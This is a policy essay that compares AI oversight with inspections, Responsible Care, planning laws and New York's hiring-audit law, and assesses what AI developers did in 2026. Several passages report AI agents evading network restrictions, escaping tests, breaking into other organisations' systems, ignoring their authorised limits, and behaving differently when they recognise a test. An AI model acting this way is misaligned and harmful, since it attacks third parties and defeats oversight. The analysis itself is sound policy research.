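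The *International AI Safety Report* noted that some AI models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. This need not involve fraud, because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Regulators could respond much as they did with cars, by disguising tests as normal use and studying records of what the model does for customers. This works best for behaviour common enough to appear in those records. Researchers could test a Volkswagen by driving it on a highway, but waiting for a real biological attack to see how a model behaves would be too dangerous.

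### Do inspections reduce harm?

Inspectors often choose workplaces where they expect trouble, so inspected firms already differ from other firms. A study that simply compares the two can therefore give highly inaccurate results, as AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains. California avoided this problem by choosing some of its workplace safety inspections at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that officials could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no harm to the firms' survival, sales, employment or wages, although a study of this size could miss small effects.

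Extra inspections had much less effect in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where they had also run the audit experiment. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but these plants complied only slightly more.

The programme did not make the regulator more likely to find the extreme polluters, according to Duflo and colleagues. Yet an earlier version of the paper reported that plants in the group were more than twice as likely to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation. An agency that judged itself by its number of inspections and citations would have missed the failure to find more of the extreme polluters.

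The regulator had already been choosing its targets carefully. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In a simulation, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. They also found that its information about pollution was poor, so better monitoring could have reduced emissions further.

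The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A Californian inspector who found a saw without a guard could probably get the firm to fix it, even if the firm was no worse than average. Duflo and colleagues found that the costs of enforcement in Gujarat fell mostly on extreme polluters. An ordinary violator there therefore had less to fear from another visit. More inspections help if the inspectors can recognise a problem and the firm expects to have to fix it.

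An AI regulator would oversee few companies, so the hard part would be deciding which models, teams and records to examine inside each one. Incident reports and whistleblowers could help it choose, as local knowledge helped the regulator in Gujarat. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because a developer that can predict where officials will look can put its best work there.

### Promises without sanctions

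In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Partly because of this accident, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Member companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. According to King and Lenox, a company that used less paper in its offices could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

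King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using federal data on toxic releases that covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to belong to the programme. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. In one type of analysis, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies.

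The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully reported that it had adopted Responsible Care and polluted much less than before, even though the programme may have had nothing to do with the improvement. King and Lenox could see this possibility only because they also had data on companies that hadn't joined.

Members may have looked dirtier in the study because they reported their emissions more honestly. The programme may also have reduced accidents, which the data on routine releases wouldn't show. Still, the results fit the worry that companies use a voluntary code to improve their reputation without doing the expensive work.

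In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative of the industry said it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and on impartial checks of whether members comply.

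The White House Accord is stronger than the early Responsible Care program in that the companies promised to hire outside auditors, but it is no stronger on sanctions.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to study when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

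If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary promises will work best for developers that are already fairly careful and worst for the least careful ones, which need them most. A promise that a developer makes mainly to escape a threat may also be worth less than it seems. Regulators could still use such a promise, but they would have to keep monitoring the developer afterwards.

### Plans that the law requires

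California's SB 53 and the chemical industry's Responsible Care both ask companies to write their own risk plans. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) puts Responsible Care in the same category as a federal rule on preventing chemical accidents, because neither prescribes a technology. But a government can enforce the federal rule and not Responsible Care, so SB 53, as a law, is more comparable to other laws that require plans.

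Several American states have passed management-based laws for toxic chemicals. These laws require factories to review how they use the chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories across states and found that those under these laws reduced their reported toxic releases more than others did.

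This is the most encouraging evidence for the approach that California and New York have taken to AI, but it calls for caution because the factories reported their own releases. A company might report less pollution because it polluted less or because it calculated its emissions differently. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can check the reports.

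The other reason planning laws may do less for AI than they did for solvents is that the planning may not pay for itself. A factory that studies its use of an expensive solvent may find that it can buy less of it, and so recover the cost of the plan. A developer that studies its model's dangers may instead find a reason to delay the launch.

### How AI compares

| Field | Can anyone measure the harm? | Does the product stay fixed? | How many firms? | Can the regulator hire experts? | Who can order a stop? |
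|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | Yes, though crashes are rare | Mostly, and major changes need approval | Two dominate | Only partly, so it relies on manufacturers' staff | The FAA and foreign regulators |
| New drugs | Usually, but rare side effects appear late | Yes | Hundreds | Yes, with help from fees | The FDA |
| US nuclear plants | Faults, yes; major accidents are too rare | Mostly, for decades | A few dozen at most | Yes | The NRC |
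| Car emissions | Yes, at the exhaust | Mostly, though software can change | Dozens | Yes | Regulators that approve new models |
| Californian workplaces | Yes, because injuries are common | No, but most hazards are familiar | Many thousands | Yes | State inspectors, for serious hazards |
| Responsible Care | Toxic releases, yes; accidents less well | Plants change slowly | 130 to 160 members studied | It had no regulator of its own | Nobody in the programme |
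| Frontier AI | Everyday failures, yes; catastrophes, no | No, it changes within weeks or months | About eight | With difficulty | The Commission in the EU and the internet regulator in China; US officials have used export powers |

The lessons about incentives transfer to AI best, because they depend little on the technology. Boeing's employees and Gujarat's auditors both had reasons to keep bad news from the regulator, and an auditor who depends on an AI developer has similar reasons. Nothing about AI makes a promise without sanctions more reliable than it was in the chemical industry. The Volkswagen case may apply even more strongly to AI, because an engineer had to program the cars to cheat, while an AI system might learn to cheat without anyone intending it.

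Approving a product once and then mostly leaving it alone works much less well for AI than for drugs. A pill that the FDA approved ten years ago still contains the same molecule, but an AI developer may replace a model before officials have finished examining it. The developer can also change the safeguards or add new tools without changing the model. Regulators could require new tests after important changes, as they do for aircraft, but they would have to decide which changes are important. The FAA got this wrong with MCAS, even though Boeing took years to develop the aircraft.

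It will also be much harder to learn whether AI rules work. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% fall in injuries by studying 818 workplaces because people often get hurt at work. Catastrophes are so rare that we would learn very little about a new AI rule, or about a lax private regulator, from a decade without one, and one catastrophe wouldn't prove that the rule had failed.

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators acted on what they learned. AI regulators can do the same with incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its agents. But regulators will learn little about biological weapons from investigating escaped agents, and they should not wait for a first biological weapons disaster to learn from.

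The 737 MAX also shows why it helps to have more than one authority that can halt a product's use. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. If the US government is reluctant to restrict an American model, the European Commission can still act in its own market. But no authority can withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded, in the way that airlines could keep every MAX on the ground until Boeing had fixed it.

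## Have AI developers changed their conduct or only their documents?

King and Lenox could test whether Responsible Care reduced pollution because chemical plants reported their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined the programme. AI developers publish no comparable figure for how dangerous their models are. Researchers have mostly studied what the companies write and sometimes what they do, neither of which directly measures risk.

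In the earlier example of the weekend test, the company changed its documents when it promised to test every model for help with biological weapons. It would have changed its conduct if biologists had spent a month on the testing, and it would have lowered the risk if the model had given novices less help. A company can improve its documents without changing its conduct, and it can put more work into safety without making its models any safer.

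### The White House promises of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- look for dangerous abilities in their models, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
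- protect unreleased model weights against theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise images and sound made by AI
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study AI's risks to society
- support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it didn't apply to any of the models the companies were selling when they signed it.

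*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of its promise. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

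The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Apple did worst with four, or 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got no points. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.

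A low score on security is hard to interpret, because a company may have weak defences or may have good ones that it keeps secret from potential thieves. High scores can mislead too. The companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-made images and sound, partly because those that made no such products got the points automatically. Every company also got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not it shared anything useful with the other members.

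The study's 30 questions therefore measure companies' documents and some practices that outsiders can see, but none of them measures risk. One such practice is rewarding people who report flaws, which anyone can check by finding a flaw and reporting it.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They didn't score the companies' conduct before July 2023, so they can't tell which ones improved. One change clearly came after the promises: OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, and the credit was for testing agreements they signed in August 2024.

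### What the safety frameworks promise

Twelve of the developers that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks have since done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

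Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, so a comparison with what the companies have already written is more informative. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Most of the frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but they are much weaker on what would make it stop. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, and many use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

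This study assesses only companies' written safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company gets credit for having a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to matter. A company with the median score could also triple it by copying paragraphs from its rivals, which would take a lawyer a few days and might change nothing in the laboratory. The researchers say that closing this gap in scores could make AI substantially safer if better frameworks go with lower risk, but whether they do is still the main open question.

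The companies' ranking depends on what researchers count. Meta scores 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers factors such as safety research and reports on individual models, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, which produced the framework study, also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score so that others can check them.

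The study compares documents with conduct in one case, that of xAI. The company's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in hacking tests, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework that August no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a public report on a model's abilities and tests, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The company may have had other reasons for dropping the thresholds, but they can't have done much to restrain it if it dropped them around the time its model exceeded them.

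More encouragingly, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards after testing their models for biological-weapons risks in 2025. These safeguards are evidence that developers changed their conduct, and they came before California's law took effect. They are weaker evidence that risk fell, because they may be easy to get around.

### What staff say about their own companies

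*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", meaning companies' efforts to make AI fair, private, transparent and safe. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so the evidence is mainly employees' descriptions of what happens in practice.

Employees describe changes in practice. Before about 2022, they often said they tested models for unfairness only after a scandal, or because one colleague cared about it. More recent studies found specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and widely used software for checking models. In one of the few studies that followed people over time, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

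But in more than 120 of the 161 papers, the work had too little support within the company. Employees said they had to fit it into deadlines set by product teams, and some feared it was turning into box-ticking. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in their software without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Studies of finance, health care and recruitment found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it.

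The review cautiously concludes that symbolic compliance "may already be emerging". This is reasonable because the interviews show how new jobs and procedures can leave decisions unchanged, but can't show how often this happens.

The review also suggests that a law can affect companies before anyone enforces it. Employees often cited future rules, such as the EU's AI Act, when they asked managers for money and staff. Companies expecting regulation created internal policies and specialist jobs. If this also happens at frontier developers, some of the benefit of a law like SB 53 may have come before it took effect. But managers who fund this work to avoid fines may want to do only what the law requires.

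These findings may not apply well to OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications, and the review calls for more research on frontier developers. People may also describe their own work too favourably. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible-AI programme, although their conclusions are not favourable to the industry.

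### When a company decides whether the law applies

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which took effect in July 2023, is an early example of how a duty to publish can fail. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often prompts further investigation.

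For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low total, 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers that published no audit broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview may have no duty to publish anything, while another firm with identical software does. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software. *Null Compliance* uses its title phrase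 for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean either a violation or an exemption.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This might mean that hiring software is mostly fair. It might also mean that employers with bad results decided that the law didn't cover them, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the law's penalties of up to $1,500 a day. The published results are therefore weak evidence of how fair hiring software is overall.

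New York City did little to check whether companies were following its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them were sent to the wrong place.

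Frontier developers have less freedom to exempt themselves. A company can hardly claim that it hasn't used 10^26 operations when its data centres cost billions of dollars. But it still makes many smaller decisions about coverage, such as whether an escaped agent counts as a reportable incident or whether a promised safeguard applies to a particular model. OpenAI made the second kind of decision about GPT-5.3-Codex. If a regulator sees only the cases a company has judged to be covered, the reports could look as reassuring as New York's audits.

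### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

A company's decisions under pressure can show more about how it behaves than its documents do. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026, and no authority had publicly ordered any of them.

| Decision | What changed | Best-supported cause | Another plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Paper | Competition | A belief that pausing alone wouldn't make AI safer |
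| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Practice | The Hugging Face attack | Fear of liability |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, August | Practice | Intrusions by its own models | Fear of liability |
| OpenAI pauses more work, September | Practice | Another escape | Investigations by several authorities |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Practice | Bad results in internal tests | Protecting its business |

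Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy instead centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic's framework first in their study, but they scored the older version, which still included this pledge, one of its firmest.

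Competition is the best-supported cause because the new condition refers to competitors. In the earlier example, three quarters of the cost of delaying a launch came from losing customers to a rival. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that stopping alone would do no good, because less careful companies would carry on. That is a serious argument, but it leads to the same policy as commercial interest, so we can't infer from the decision which of the two motivated the company.

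Anthropic may also have revised its policy because it feared liability. SB 53, which penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, had taken effect eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework in December, so it isn't clear that the pledge in its older policy would have been legally binding. The revision also took effect on the day the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over military use. This was probably a coincidence, since Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy and the Pentagon wanted something else.

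OpenAI's first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. It announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A month later, it said it had halted external tests of hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

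In both cases the pause came soon after the incident and affected the kind of work that had gone wrong, which supports the companies' account that they were responding to a safety problem. But a company that cared only about its legal position might have behaved in much the same way. A company that knows its agents have attacked someone can expect lawsuits, and a pause will help its lawyers argue that it took the problem seriously. The European Commission had also just gained the power to fine developers.

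Anthropic paused some training and tests in August, six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a company may pause without a written promise to do so. But the pause was narrower than the old pledge, which could have stopped the development of a new model.

The pauses may also have disrupted the companies less than they seem to have. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run, and it hasn't shown that the August pause delayed any product. The public also has to rely on the companies' own announcements for most of what it knows about how much work stopped.

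On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. News agencies tied the pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India reported that the training incident triggered it, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

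The September escape came a few weeks after OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, and the agent still got past some of them. But asking a chatbot questions is far less harmful than breaking into a company, and this time OpenAI caught the agent and stopped the run. Its monitoring may have improved more than its containment.

OpenAI probably made its largest sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI risked losing customers by waiting. The decision is better evidence of a change in practice than any framework, because a company that only wanted to look safe could have released the model with a long report.

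Even so, it isn't clear that safety was the only reason. Businesses won't trust their data to a model that ignores its limits. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Bloomberg, and several authorities were investigating it, so another scandal would have been very expensive. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, despite that model's top rating for cyber risk. OpenAI seems to have been willing to sell a model with dangerous abilities behind safeguards, but not one it couldn't rely on to follow instructions.

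The companies' leaders have said they want to slow down for safety's sake. When Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its progress, Altman agreed. They may well mean it. But Amodei also asked for coordination between companies, which would reduce what Anthropic would lose by slowing down.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

None of this evidence has a comparison group as good as the one in the Californian study of workplace inspections. There are only about eight leading AI developers, and SB 53 covers most of them at once. There are probably too few frontier developers near the law's $500 million revenue threshold for researchers to learn much by comparing companies just above and just below it.

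The rules also copy what some companies were already doing. Suppose that six of eight developers published a framework before the law required it, and all eight do so afterwards. A before-and-after comparison would attribute two frameworks to the law. That count could be too high, because the last two developers might have published anyway, or too low, because some of the first six may have acted because they expected the law. A study that compared 2025 with 2026 would miss the law's effect on any company that changed early.

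In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced a serious incident, a newly empowered European regulator and a great deal of bad publicity within about three weeks. If it became more careful in August, any of these could be the reason. We could learn more from a developer that faced the same laws but had no incident, though outsiders would have to know what it did before and after.

Finally, developers supply most of the numbers themselves, so changes in them are hard to interpret. OpenAI told California's attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. If it reports fewer next year, it may have built better containment, monitored its agents less closely or defined the term more narrowly. An increase may come from more honest reporting.

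### Evidence that would separate substance from form

One of the most useful checks would be an unannounced second test. A regulator could choose a few results from a developer's published report and have other people repeat the tests on the model that customers use. The Comptroller's staff did something similar with New York's 32 companies, although they only checked documents. If the developer reported carefully, the two sets of results should usually be close. Even identical results wouldn't show that the test measures the danger, so the testers should also try methods the developer didn't choose.

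Officials could also compare what a company published with what its staff wrote to one another at the time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal such internal records. Honest reports contain mistakes, but the mistakes shouldn't all favour the company. If ten differences were each equally likely to make the model look safer or more dangerous, all ten would make it look safer only about once in 1,000 cases. Results clustered just below a danger threshold would be another warning sign, as they were in Gujarat's pollution readings.

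A cancelled or delayed release best shows that a developer has changed its conduct when the company has a lot to lose and nobody outside knows about the problem. The clearest example would be a developer that finds a danger in private, has no similar model on sale, and waits while a rival launches. Ideally, its safety framework would have stated in advance which result would stop the launch. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a case unless the company told them, so an auditor would need access to records of both released and unreleased models.

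The same records would show whether developers cut tests short when a launch is close. If a developer planned a month of work by biologists and regularly cut it to a weekend as the date approached, its framework would have little influence on its practice. If it regularly delayed the launch instead, the framework would be affecting what the company does, even if the company had adopted it for selfish reasons. Its motives matter less here than whether it keeps protecting the tests after the publicity fades.

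The best available measure of risk itself may be how often people can get past a model's safeguards, and how often agents escape from tests, when outsiders look equally hard each time. An independent team could spend the same number of hours attacking each new model and report how far it got. The attackers would have to keep up with new methods, and more capable models would give agents more ways to escape, so safety could improve even if the success rate stayed constant. But if the team needed two hours to get dangerous help from one model and two months to get it from the next, the developer would have changed its conduct.
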